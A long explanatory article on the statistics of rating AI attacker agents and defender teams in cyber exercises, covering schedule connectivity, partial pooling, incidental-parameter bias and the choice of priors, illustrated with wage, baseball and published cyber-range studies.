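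### Weak links in wage data

Economists have studied these problems with much larger tables. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, analysed the pay of over one million French workers at more than 500,000 firms. Their model adds a worker effect and a firm effect to explain the logarithm of pay. A worker who changes employer links two firms, much as an agent that plays two teams links those teams.

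Even a table of that size can split into disconnected groups. Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz applied their grouping procedure to the French data and found 141,552 separate groups. The largest contained 84% of the workers but only 64% of the firms. Most of the others were tiny, with an average of 1.4 workers and 1.3 firms.

Their exact calculation gave a correlation of −0.28 between worker and firm effects, which would mean that better-paid types of worker tended to work for lower-paying firms. The original 1999 study had found a weak positive correlation, but it used an approximation because of the limits of its computers.

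But an exact solution can be misleading too. If a firm's estimated effect is too high by chance, its workers' estimated effects tend to be too low, because the two have to add up to the workers' pay. When few workers move, these errors are large and can create a spurious negative correlation between worker and firm effects. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) reports that Andrews, Gill, Schank and Upward (2008) found this bias, and that it affects many data sets. Using a new method on Austrian data with few observations for each worker and firm, *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms* (Borovičková and Shimer, 2019) estimated a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6, whereas the usual two-way estimates suggested no correlation.

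In a match, the bias should have the opposite sign, because the equation subtracts the team's strength. If a team's strength is overestimated, the strength of the agents that met it is overestimated too. The organisers can then appear to have given the strongest agents the strongest opponents.

The same errors exaggerate how much agents differ. If four identical agents each played six even matches, their estimated abilities would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits, all of it noise. An analyst who ignored this noise would conclude that one agent was clearly the most dangerous.

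#### How one link can dominate

Jochmans and Weidner show that, if every observation has the same noise variance, the variance of each estimate is that noise variance multiplied by a factor that depends only on the schedule. Organisers can therefore use the figure of 4 for the noise variance and compare schedules before anyone plays.

Suppose the same two halves play every match on one network, and we add a single match between A and Team 4. The schedule is now connected. The standard error of the difference between A and B, who share three teams, is still about 1.2, but between A and C it is 2.3. Every comparison between the halves depends on the added match, which alone contributes a variance of 4, and more matches within the halves can't reduce that contribution.

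A common shortcut bases the standard error only on how many observations each person has. A has seven matches in this schedule and C has six, so the shortcut gives 1.1, less than half the correct figure. Jochmans and Weidner found a similar problem in data on almost 12,000 North Carolina teachers linked through shared pupils. In a simple model, the usual standard errors for the teachers' effects were on average about 40% smaller than the true ones.

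Because the match between A and Team 4 is the only link between the two halves, they separate again if a server fails and the organisers cancel it. Kline describes how economists who correct for the bias in these models often keep only "leave-out connected" firms, a stricter standard under which the network must stay connected after the loss of any one worker. An exercise schedule should likewise stay connected after the loss of any one match.

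The estimates also depend on how organisers choose the matches. Bonhomme and colleagues note that the wage model allows good workers to gather at good firms, but requires the unexplained part of pay to be unrelated to who works where. Similarly, organisers of an exercise can plan to give strong agents strong opponents, but should not add a rematch because a result surprised them. A model with random effects for agents and teams also assumes that an agent's ability is unrelated to the strength of the teams it meets. Drawing lots for a fixed schedule satisfies both conditions.

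### Two published schedules

In all the defended runs of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker was Claude Opus 4.6. It faced two AI defenders, one running on the same model and the other on a smaller model called alias2-mini. Most of the researchers work at the security company Alias Robotics, whose name partly matches the smaller model's, so they may have a commercial interest.

The sessions lasted 60 minutes and took place on two simulated networks, one with 6 machines and the other with 30. Each machine held a flag, a hidden token that the attacker could collect as proof of access. The defense strategies included protecting one key machine, putting a separate defender on each machine, and giving one defender control of all the machines. The cells show the flags the attacker captured.

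| Network | Defence | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One key machine | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | A defender on each machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 6 machines | One defender for all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | One web server | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One database machine | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One employee's machine | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
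| 30 machines | A defender on each machine | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One defender for all machines | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With no defender, the attacker captured 6 of 6 and 20 of 30.

The paper does not report how many times each of these cells was run. Its appendix shows one timeline for each combination of defender and strategy on the smaller network, so each cell probably represents a single run. The flags within a run are not independent matches, because many machines had the same weakness and an attacker that could enter one could often enter the others.

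The design allows a fair comparison of the two defenders because both faced the same attacker, using the same strategies on the same networks. Their results differ in only one of the eight rows, by one flag. In four rows the attacker captured nothing from either defender, so those rows cannot show which is stronger. The strategies can also be compared, and the difference between protecting one machine and protecting them all is too large to dismiss easily. But with only one attacker, the design cannot separate the attacker's ability from the overall level or show whether another agent would have broken through.

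Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini also attacked undefended networks, where Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags and alias2-mini captured none. Adding these runs would connect the two attackers in the graph. But a score of zero gives no finite estimate of how much weaker alias2-mini is, and the runs provide no evidence of how it would fare against a defender.

Their percentages for "defender success" also need careful interpretation. The defender of the database machine is credited with preventing 33% of the captures, but the attacker took the same 20 flags when nobody was defending.

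A separate test on a simulated company network shows how much results can vary between runs. The attacker took full control of 11 of 13 machines in one undefended session and 6 in another, in which some workstations crashed. It took 6 when Opus 4.6 defended and 11 when alias2-mini did. The researchers describe the fall from 11 to 6 as a 45% reduction, but one of the undefended sessions also ended at 6. They acknowledge that, because runs vary, the evaluation should be statistical instead of relying on single runs.

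In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses language models to plan attack paths, the sequences of steps by which an attacker moves through a network. They tested it on six teams of human defenders at CIDeX 2025, a large cyber defence exercise in Singapore. Each team faced three scenarios over three days. Human experts wrote two of them, which were the same for every team. In the third, Teams 1 to 3 faced path A from AEGIS and Teams 4 to 6 faced path B.

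The outcomes were questionnaire ratings, not wins. Seventy-five participants rated all three scenarios on how much they learned and how engaging, believable and challenging each scenario was. The average differences between AEGIS and human scenarios were less than 0.05 standard deviations. The assignment of paths barely weakens this comparison because every participant rated both kinds of scenario.

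Comparing path A directly with path B confounds the paths with the teams. If Teams 1 to 3 gave higher ratings, they might have had a better path or been more generous. The two shared scenarios can correct for this if the effects are additive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Teams 1 to 3 rated path A at 5.8 and the shared scenarios at 5.6, while Teams 4 to 6 rated path B at 5.4 and the shared scenarios at 5.2. Each group rated its path 0.2 above the shared scenarios, so the adjusted difference between the paths is zero, compared with a raw difference of 0.4.

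The correction fails if Teams 1 to 3 were especially well suited to path A. Tung and colleagues note that paths and teams are confounded. They report a supplementary test that found no significant interaction, but the test had limited power.

The indirect route would also give a less precise estimate in an exercise that recorded only wins and losses. With one even match for each team on each scenario, the standard error for the difference between the two paths would be 2.0 logits, compared with 1.2 if all six teams had faced both paths.

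## What does partial pooling do when a pairing is seen only once or twice?

In the invented exercise, Agent B met Team 1 once, on the hard network, and lost. An analyst who used only that match would put B's chance of beating Team 1 at 0%, or at 100% if B had won. Statisticians call this no pooling, because each pairing's estimate uses only that pairing's matches. Complete pooling gives every pairing the overall rate of 14 wins in 24 matches, or 58%, regardless of who played.

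Partial pooling estimates each attacker's effect from its own results and from the distribution of all the attackers, and it does the same for the teams. This is a compromise between using only a pairing's one or two results, which treats luck as skill, and giving every attacker and every team the same estimate, which assumes that they don't differ at all. Partial pooling pulls each estimate toward the group average. This pull is called shrinkage, and it is stronger for attackers and teams with less data.

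### The weight on an attacker's own results

Suppose that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread τ. Suppose also that n matches give an attacker a raw estimate y of its ability θ, with a normal error of variance v/n. The most probable ability has to fit both the results and the distribution, so it is the value of θ that minimises

(y − θ)²/(v/n) + θ²/τ²

The first term grows as θ moves away from the attacker's own results, and the second grows as θ moves away from the average. Setting the slope to zero gives

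θ = [τ²/(τ² + v/n)] × y

The expression in brackets is the weight on the attacker's own results. The rest of the weight goes to the group average, which is zero here.

When v = 4, as it is for even matches, and τ = 1, the weight on an attacker's own results is n/(n + 4). That is 20% after one match, 33% after two, 50% after four and 60% after six. These figures depend heavily on τ, which the analyst has to estimate or assume.

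When attackers have played different numbers of matches, shrinkage can change how they rank. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) shows this in a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points. After shrinkage, the first city's excess fell to 3.5% and the second's to 19%, and the first city dropped from 1st to 12th.

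The formula fails for very short records of wins and losses. After a single win, the raw estimate is infinite, so the pooled estimate is infinite even when the raw estimate gets only 20% of the weight. The variance of 4 is also accurate only near even odds. For an attacker with a 90% chance of winning, the variance is larger, which reduces the weight after one match from 20% to 8%.

### One win, worked exactly

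We can avoid both problems by using the probability of each win or loss directly. Suppose an attacker faces average opposition, against which an average attacker would have an even chance. Its own chance of winning is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With a spread of 1, the most probable ability is the value that maximises

wins × log(p) + losses × log(1 − p) − θ²/2

The slope of this expression is zero when

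wins × (1 − p) − losses × p = θ

For an attacker that has only won, this becomes

wins × (1 − p) = θ

The left side falls as θ rises, so there is exactly one solution, which you can check with a calculator. For one win, θ = 0.40 gives p = 0.60, and 1 × 0.40 = 0.40. For two wins, θ = 0.675 gives p = 0.6626, and 2 × 0.3374 = 0.675. The table gives the results for several records. The intervals are rough because they assume the remaining uncertainty about θ is normally distributed.

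| Record | Raw win rate | Most probable ability | Chance against average opposition | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 0 losses | 100% | 0.40 | 60% | 20% to 90% |
| 2 wins, 0 losses | 100% | 0.67 | 66% | 28% to 91% |
| 4 wins, 2 losses | 67% | 0.40 | 60% | 30% to 84% |
| 5 wins, 1 loss | 83% | 0.83 | 70% | 38% to 89% |
| 6 wins, 0 losses | 100% | 1.29 | 78% | 48% to 94% |

Before any match, the assumed distribution gives 95% of attackers a win probability between 12% and 88%. After one win, an attacker's range is 20% to 90%, which still comes mostly from the assumed distribution. An attacker with one win in one match gets the same estimate as one with four wins in six, though the longer record leaves less uncertainty. An attacker with five wins and one loss ranks above one with two wins and no losses.

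The earlier weights still work as a shortcut if we count each win as a reading of +2 logits and each loss as −2, which is a good approximation near even odds. The shortcut gives 0.40 (20% of 2) after one win, 0.67 after two, and 1.20 after six, which is a little below the exact 1.29.

### What other matches reveal about a pairing

So far we have assumed an opponent of known, average strength. In a real exercise, the analyst has to estimate the attacker, team and scenario effects together, and every match provides information about all three.

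B's loss to Team 1 is the only direct evidence about that pairing. But B's other five matches are evidence about B's ability, Team 1's other three about the team's strength, and the other seven on the hard network about the network's difficulty. The table shows how much each match contributes to the estimated logit for B against Team 1 on the hard network. The calculation assumes a spread of 1 for agents and for teams, a variance of 4 for every match, and no pooling of the three difficulties.

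| Match | Number | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against Team 1 on the hard network | 1 | 32% | 32% |
| B against Team 4 on the hard network | 1 | 19% | 19% |
| B's matches on the other two networks | 4 | 5% | 19% |
| Team 1's other matches | 3 | 7% to 9% | 24% |
| Hard-network matches without B or Team 1 | 6 | 8% to 9% | 49% |
| All other matches | 9 | −4% to −7% | −42% |

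(The combined weights add up to 100% before rounding.)

The pairing's own match has more influence than any other single match, but about two-thirds of the weight comes from the other matches. Some weights are negative because a win by C over Team 2 on the easy network makes Team 2 look weaker and the network look easier, so B's own wins over Team 2 and on that network are less impressive.

These weights come from the normal approximation, which is crude when the odds are far from even. If we use the win and loss probabilities directly and keep the same spreads, the most probable values give B a 10% chance of beating Team 1 on the hard network. If B had won that match and every other result had stayed the same, the estimate would have been 37%. A single result still matters a lot, but it moves the estimate by 27 percentage points instead of 100.

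The organisers therefore don't need to repeat each pairing to learn about an attacker. B met each team only once, but it played six matches in total, so the estimate of its ability uses roughly the 60% weight given to a six-match record.

All four agents met the same six teams, so differences between teams cancel out when the agents are compared. Bao and Booth (2021), in *Mixed Models and Shrinkage Estimation for Balanced and Unbalanced Designs*, simulated a complete design like this one and an incomplete design, in which different treatments (here, agents) appear in different blocks (here, teams). Each design had 21 treatments and 210 observations. Partial pooling had a lower average error than no pooling in both designs, and its advantage was larger in the incomplete one. The advantage shrank as the differences between blocks grew. The simulated outcomes were continuous measurements, which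 contain more information than wins and losses, so the gains may not be the same size for matches.

All this borrowing relies on the additive model, so it can mislead if Team 1 is unusually good at stopping B.

### Why separate estimates go wrong

An analyst can avoid assuming a distribution of abilities by estimating every attacker separately. A bigger exercise will not solve this approach's problem of having too little data per attacker if it grows by adding new attackers that each play only one or two matches.

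Neyman and Scott (1948) identified the general problem in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. They distinguished structural parameters, which affect an unlimited number of observations, from incidental parameters, each of which affects only a few. If an exercise keeps adding attackers that play two matches each on the same two networks, the networks' difficulties are structural parameters and the attackers' abilities are incidental ones.

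One of Neyman and Scott's examples is an instrument that measures many different quantities, twice each, with the same unknown error variance. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable, estimates each quantity by the average of its two readings. The readings are closer to their own average than to the true value, so this method underestimates the error variance. With two readings per quantity, the estimate approaches half the true variance, and with n readings it approaches (n − 1)/n of it. Measuring more quantities doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown value to estimate. Neyman and Scott acknowledged that this particular bias is easy to correct, but they used the example to show that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer.

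#### Two networks and a doubled difference

In the Rasch model, the same problem exaggerates differences in difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that many agents each attack two undefended networks once, and that 190 beat only the easier network while 70 beat only the harder one. The results of agents that beat both networks or neither give no information about which network is harder.

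Joint maximum likelihood estimates every ability and both difficulties at once. It places an agent with one win and one loss exactly halfway between the two difficulties, because the agent's expected number of wins at that ability is one. If the difficulties differ by d, the agent's ability is d/2 above the easier network's difficulty, and its modeled chance of winning on that network is 1/(1 + e^(−d/2)). Of the 260 agents with one win and one loss, 190, or 73%, won on the easier network. The logit of 73% is 1, so joint maximum likelihood sets d/2 to 1 and estimates a difference of 2 logits.

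The correct value of d is 1. Among agents that win exactly one of the two matches, the chance that the win came on the easier network is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), whatever their abilities, because ability cancels in Rasch's comparison. The logit of 73% is therefore d, not d/2. Arellano (2003), in *Discrete choices with panel data*, gives the same derivation for people observed twice, following work by Erling Andersen. The estimate that treats the logit as d/2 converges to twice the true value, however many people take part.

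del Pino, San Martín and colleagues, in *On the Relationships Between Sum Score Based Estimation and Joint Maximum Likelihood*, offer another explanation. They point out that joint maximum likelihood gives the same difficulties as a model in which everyone with the same total has exactly the same ability. In reality, the agents with one win include strong agents that were unlucky and weak ones that were lucky. The model ignores this mixture.

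The bias shrinks as each participant provides more observations. In *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, Greene (2004) simulated 1,000 groups, each with its own effect, and estimated a coefficient whose true value was 1.

| Observations per group | Average estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.07 |

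Raising the number of groups from 100 to 1,000 did not remove the bias. An attacker in the invented exercise plays six matches, so it would fall between the third and fourth rows.

For two questions, halving the estimate corrects the bias exactly. For K questions, researchers have often multiplied the estimate by (K − 1)/K. *Correcting Unconditional Parameter Estimates in the Rasch Model for Inconsistency* (Jansen, van den Wollenberg and Wierda, 1988) argues that Andersen proved this correction only for two questions and that a well-known simulation supporting the general version used faulty logic. One problem was that the simulation always drew difficulties from a distribution symmetric around zero.

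A table of matches has incidental parameters on both sides, one for each attacker and one for each defender. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016), which describes software for such two-way tables, notes that the estimates fail to converge to the true values if either side has a fixed number of observations per effect. The problem goes away if both sides grow fast enough. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves that separate estimates can converge even when people answer only a small fraction of the questions, provided that there are many people and many questions. Live exercises with four agents and six teams are far too small to meet that condition.

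### Conditional and marginal likelihood

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) names the two usual remedies, conditional and marginal maximum likelihood.

Conditional maximum likelihood uses the probability of the results given each agent's total number of wins. For the two networks above, it keeps only the agents with exactly one win and estimates the difference in difficulty as log(190/70), or 1.0. *Two-Item Testing*, a short note on this case, stresses that the method needs no information about the distribution of abilities, which is what Rasch had wanted.

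Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2025), in *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects*, review how far the idea extends. Conditioning works if we can find two patterns of results with the same totals, because the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on the effects we want to eliminate. A simple case has two agents and two teams. B beat Team 3 and lost to Team 4, while C lost to Team 3 and beat Team 4. If all four results had been reversed, each agent and each team would still have had one win and one loss. Comparing the two patterns eliminates the agents' abilities and the teams' strengths, and leaves only the difficulties of the networks.

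This method can use little of the data. Of the 90 such blocks of two agents and two teams in the invented exercise, only six have the required pattern, and all six include B's loss to Team 4. If B had won that match, no other arrangement of wins and losses would have had the same totals for every agent and team, so the conditional likelihood would have contained no information about difficulty.

It also eliminates the quantities the organisers want. An analyst can condition on the teams' totals alone and still estimate the agents' abilities, but estimating the teams' strengths then takes a second step. In the usual second step for tests, which Jansen and colleagues describe, the analyst treats the estimated difficulties as known and estimates each person's ability separately. With six matches or fewer, that brings back the noise that pooling was meant to reduce.

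Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the unknown abilities. For each possible spread and set of difficulties, it calculates the probability of the results under every combination of abilities, weighting each combination by how likely it is. For example, 25% of attackers would win both of two even matches if they all had the same ability, compared with 29% if the spread were 1. The analyst can then use the fitted distribution to estimate each attacker's ability by partial pooling.

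Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956), in *Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that treating incidental parameters as independent draws from a common distribution restores convergence under fairly general conditions, even if the form of the distribution is unknown. Most software, including `glmer`, assumes a normal distribution. The software can average over each person separately in an ordinary test, but a crossed exercise with random effects for four agents and six teams requires averaging over ten linked unknowns at once, so `glmer` uses an approximation.

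| Method | What happens to the abilities | Main weakness in a small exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Estimated one by one, with the difficulties | Exaggerates differences |
| Conditional | Eliminated by fixing the totals | Discards most of the data |
| Marginal | Averaged over a distribution | Depends on the assumed distribution |

The marginal method can do worse than the others if its assumptions are wrong. Greene also compared three estimators for a probit model, a close relative of the logit model, with three observations per group and two coefficients whose true values were 1. Greene called random effects, the marginal method, "overwhelmingly the worst of the three". Its average estimates were 0.42 and 2.63, compared with 1.87 and 1.77 for separate effects and 0.95 and 0.66 for ignoring the groups.

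In that simulation, however, Greene deliberately correlated the group effects with the explanatory variables, which breaks the random-effects assumption. The same would happen in a live exercise if organisers sent their strongest agents to the hardest networks. Those agents would win there fairly often, and the model would underestimate how hard the networks are. This is another reason to draw lots for the schedule.

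### Why a biased estimate can be closer to the truth

Shrinkage makes a strong attacker's estimate too low on average and a weak attacker's too high. This bias is a deliberate tradeoff, because shrinkage also makes the estimates vary much less from one set of matches to another.

Efron and Morris illustrated the trade-off with baseball. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their batting averages (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. One set of predictions used each player's average so far. The other shrank that average toward the group's, giving the player's own record a weight of only 21%.

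After a transformation that made the noise about equal for every player, the shrunken predictions had a total squared error of 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the players' own averages. The shrunken predictions were more accurate for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson had hit .178 so far, shrinkage raised his predicted average to .244, and he went on to hit .316.

The weight of 21% after 45 attempts is almost the same as an attacker's 20% after a single match because the players differed very little. Their estimated spread was about 0.17 logits, compared with the 1 logit assumed for attackers. If the AI agents in an exercise were as similar as these players, we would learn almost nothing from one match each about which was better.

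Shrinkage can improve estimates outside baseball too. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* bases its method on a theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, gives the version for shrinking toward the group's own average. With at least four quantities and normally distributed errors of equal variance, shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than separate estimates, whatever the true values are. Four agents meet that minimum, but three scenarios do not. Wins and losses don't have normally distributed errors, so the theorem is only a guide here.

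#### The price for unusual attackers

The theorem concerns total error, so individual estimates can get worse, as they did for three players. One was Roberto Clemente, who had hit .400 so far. Shrinkage cut his prediction to .290, but he went on to hit .346, so the new prediction was too low by slightly more than the old one was too high. Efron and Morris point out that the calculation ignored his earlier years, which had already shown that he was an exceptional hitter.

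Efron's chapter shows the same effect in a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error for each of the nine but nearly doubled it for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. The total across all ten still fell from 10.12 to 8.13.

For attackers, we can calculate where the loss begins. If w is the weight on an attacker's own results, the expected squared error of its shrunken estimate is

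w² × v/n + (1 − w)² × θ²

The first term is noise and the second is bias. The error of the unpooled estimate is v/n. In the normal approximation with the correct τ, shrinkage does worse than no pooling when θ² is greater than 2τ² + v/n. With a spread of 1 and one even match, shrinkage does worse for attackers whose ability is more than 2.4 logits from the average, about 1 in 70. With six matches, the threshold falls to 1.6 logits, which about 1 attacker in 10 exceeds. When data are scarcest, partial pooling therefore has lower expected error for all but the few attackers with extreme abilities.

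One compromise is to cap how far shrinkage can move any estimate from its own data. Efron and Morris calculated that one such cap would cut the largest possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52, while keeping 80% of the reduction in total error that shrinkage provides. A cap protects a player whose unusual record reflects unusual skill. On the actual baseball data, though, it raised the largest single error, Munson's, from 1.08 to 1.49, because his poor start was mostly bad luck.

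In a security exercise, the unusual attacker may matter most. Suppose an agent has an ability of 3 logits, enough to win 95% of its matches against average opposition. Even if it won all six of its matches, a model with a spread of 1 would put its chance of winning such a match at 78%. The top of the rough 95% interval, at 94%, would still be slightly too low.

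## How far do priors and small numbers of teams decide the estimates?

Most of the calculations so far use an assumed spread τ of 1 logit. A real analysis has to estimate τ from the results or give it a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value was before the matches. The choice greatly affects the estimates for Agents B and D of the invented exercise. The table gives their estimated chances against average opposition, assuming as before that an average attacker would have an even chance.

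| Assumed spread of abilities | Agent B (4 of 6) | Agent D (1 of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 41% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 64% | 22% |
| No pooling | 67% | 17% |

The same 12 results give a gap of less than 1 percentage point if the spread is 0.1 and a gap of 42 points if it is 2.

### Why more matches are no substitute for more teams

The spread describes how much attackers, or teams, differ from one another. Extra matches make the estimate of each team's strength more precise, but they don't add teams to compare.

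Even if every agent and team had played thousands of matches, so that we knew each ability and strength exactly, we would still be unsure about the population they came from, because four agents could be unusually alike or unusually different by luck. The table gives the 95% interval for the population's spread if the known values have a standard deviation of 1 logit and the population is normally distributed.

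| Levels | 95% interval for the spread, in logits |
|---|---|
| 3 scenarios | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 4 agents | 0.57 to 3.73 |
| 6 teams | 0.62 to 2.45 |
| 30 teams | 0.80 to 1.34 |

A six-match record would get 32% of the weight at one end of the interval for agents and 95% at the other. The interval for scenarios is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Both intervals are also best cases, because a real exercise has to estimate the abilities from a few wins and losses.

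### Estimates of exactly zero

If the teams' raw results vary more than they would by chance, maximum likelihood attributes the excess to real differences between teams. If there is no excess, the estimated spread between teams is exactly zero.

Maximum likelihood often estimates a spread of zero in small exercises. If the true spread is 1 logit and six teams play four even matches each, the normal approximation puts the chance of a zero estimate at about 30%. For four agents with six matches each, it is about 34%. More matches help here, and with 40 per team the chance falls to about 1%.

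When the spread between teams is estimated as zero, the model gives no weight to any team's own record and assigns every team the same strength. Team 1 and Team 4 would be rated equal despite their different results on identical schedules. The zero estimate also distorts predictions about teams that did not take part. If an attacker has a 60% chance against an average team, the model predicts 60% against every team. With a spread of 1, the attacker's chance would range from 17% to 91% across the middle 95% of teams.

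Gelman (2011) argued that such estimates usually mean that the data contain little information about the spread, not that the spread is close to zero. For example, suppose the six teams' raw strengths vary exactly as much as we would expect from chance alone. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the spread is then zero, but after we average over the unknown overall level, the likelihood at a spread of 1 is still 62% of the likelihood at zero, a difference far too small to conclude that the teams are equal.

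### Penalties, priors and averaging

One remedy is to add a penalty to maximum likelihood. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) proposes a default that amounts to adding log(τ) to the log-likelihood. Because log(τ) goes to minus infinity as τ approaches zero, the estimate can never be exactly zero. When ordinary maximum likelihood gives zero, the penalised estimate is about one standard error above zero. As the number of groups grows, the penalty matters less and the two estimates converge.

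The software has to average over the team strengths before it looks for the best spread. *Hierarchical priors*, part of the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models, describes the problem with maximising over the strengths and the spread together. If we set every strength to zero and let the spread shrink toward zero, the probability density of the strengths grows without bound, so the best fit makes all teams equal whatever the results were. The penalty alone can't prevent this, because it multiplies the density by only one factor of τ, while each of the six team strengths divides it by τ.

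A fully Bayesian analysis starts with a prior on the spread, updates it with the match results, and averages the predictions over every spread that remains plausible, rather than choosing one. The analyst still has to decide which prior to use.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommended starting with a uniform prior, which treats all values of the spread between groups as equally plausible. This prior needs at least three groups to give a usable answer, and with fewer than about five it tends to overestimate the spread. In data on coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, the uniform prior gave sensible results with eight schools, but with only three of them it left substantial probability on unrealistically large differences between schools.

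For small numbers of groups, Gelman preferred the half-t family. A half-t prior is the positive half of a bell-shaped t distribution centred on zero. It favours moderate spreads but has a long tail, so strong data can still pull the estimate upward. A half-normal prior has a much thinner tail, so it takes stronger data to produce a large estimate. With either prior, the analyst has to choose a scale that is large but not unreasonable.

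Gelman advised against a once-common alternative, the inverse-gamma prior on τ² with both parameters set to a tiny value such as 0.001. This prior has a sharp peak near zero, although analysts used it because it looked uninformative. Match data can never completely rule out a spread of zero, so the peak can dominate the estimate. *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2012) also argues for replacing the inverse-gamma default, and proposes the half-Cauchy, a member of the half-t family with a particularly long tail.

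In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

#### Six methods on the same results

The table shows estimates from several of these methods for the six teams whose results vary exactly as much as expected by chance. Each team has played four even matches. For the Bayesian methods, the estimate is the posterior median, with a 95% interval in brackets.

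| Method | Estimated spread of the teams | Weight on a team's own results |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0% |
| Penalty of Chung and colleagues | 0.75 | 36% |
| Uniform prior | 0.68 (0.03 to 2.8) | 35% |
| Half-t prior, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 2.5 | 0.61 (0.03 to 2.3) | 32% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 | 0.48 (0.02 to 1.6) | 24% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.1 | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.22) | 1% |

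The penalty and the two weakest priors give nearly the same results, which fits Chung and colleagues' claim that their estimate approximates the posterior median under an uninformative prior. The half-normal prior with scale 1 gives somewhat more shrinkage. The prior's scale matters much more than its family. Reducing the scale from 1 to 0.1 removes almost all the influence of a team's own results.

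For attackers or teams, I think a half-normal prior with scale 1 is a reasonable starting point. It gives about a 5% chance to a spread above 2. At a spread of 2, the middle 95% of attackers would have win chances from 2% to 98% against average opposition. A larger scale would be better if the organisers deliberately mixed very weak and very strong agents. Gelman advises treating any such prior as provisional and revising it if the results make no sense. That applies here too, but an analyst who revises the prior should report both versions.

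### What a Bayesian refit changed

In an example from education, Hardy (2026, *Autoscoring Anticlimax*) combined 890 results from eight studies in which language models marked children's short answers to ten questions. Each result measured the agreement between a model's marks and human marks.

The most elaborate version of the analysis let each question's effect vary by study, language model and training approach. It had 175 parameters, of which 165 were spreads, correlations between questions, or the equivalent. The data came from only eight studies and four training approaches, so Hardy refitted the model in Bayesian form to avoid overconfidence from estimates at the boundary. The refit used a default half-t prior from the brms package, shown in the fourth row of the table above.

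| Effect on agreement | Original 95% interval | Bayesian 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading question instead of science | −0.26 to −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| Agreement between human markers | −0.07 to 0.04 | −0.27 to 0.28 |
| GPT-style model | −0.31 to 0.04 | −0.58 to −0.14 |
| Larger model | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The first interval became about seven times as wide, and the second about five times. Both effects concern properties of the questions, of which there were only ten, so the original intervals were implausibly narrow despite the 890 results. Hardy's simpler models had also given wide intervals for these effects, which suggests that the problem was the maximum-likelihood fit of the most elaborate model.

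In the refit, the estimated disadvantage of GPT-style models grew from 0.14 to 0.37 and its interval no longer included zero, so not every conclusion became more cautious. In a live exercise, too, a better treatment of the spreads can change the estimates as well as the width of the intervals.

### Fixed or random for each factor

A fixed effect behaves like a random effect with an infinite spread, because the estimate for each level uses no information from the other levels. Choosing between fixed and random effects affects how much the model shrinks the estimates and which population the conclusions describe. The choice can differ for agents, teams and scenarios.

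#### Agents

The case for fixed effects is that the organisers usually want to compare these particular agents, for example to learn whether B is more dangerous than C, and may have no interest in a wider population of agents. It also isn't obvious what that population would be. If two of the four agents run on versions of the same model, they are probably more like each other than like the other two, and a single normal distribution ignores this.

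The case for random effects is that six matches give very noisy estimates. In the normal approximation, B's lead over C is 0.7 logits with a standard error of 1.2 when agents are fixed effects. When they are random effects with a spread of 1, the lead is about 0.4 with a standard error of 0.9. The probability that B is better than C is about 73% with fixed effects, if we treat all differences as equally plausible beforehand, and about 67% with random effects.

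As a compromise, the analyst can give each agent's ability a normal prior with a spread fixed in advance, such as 1 logit. The estimates still shrink, but the model no longer has to estimate the spread from four agents. I prefer this for a very small exercise, provided the analyst repeats the calculation with spreads of 0.5 and 2 logits.

#### Teams

The case for random effects is stronger for teams. The six teams usually represent many others, and an organisation reading the results wants to know how an attacker would fare against its own defenders. A model with fixed team effects can't predict that without an extra assumption about how new teams differ from the six.

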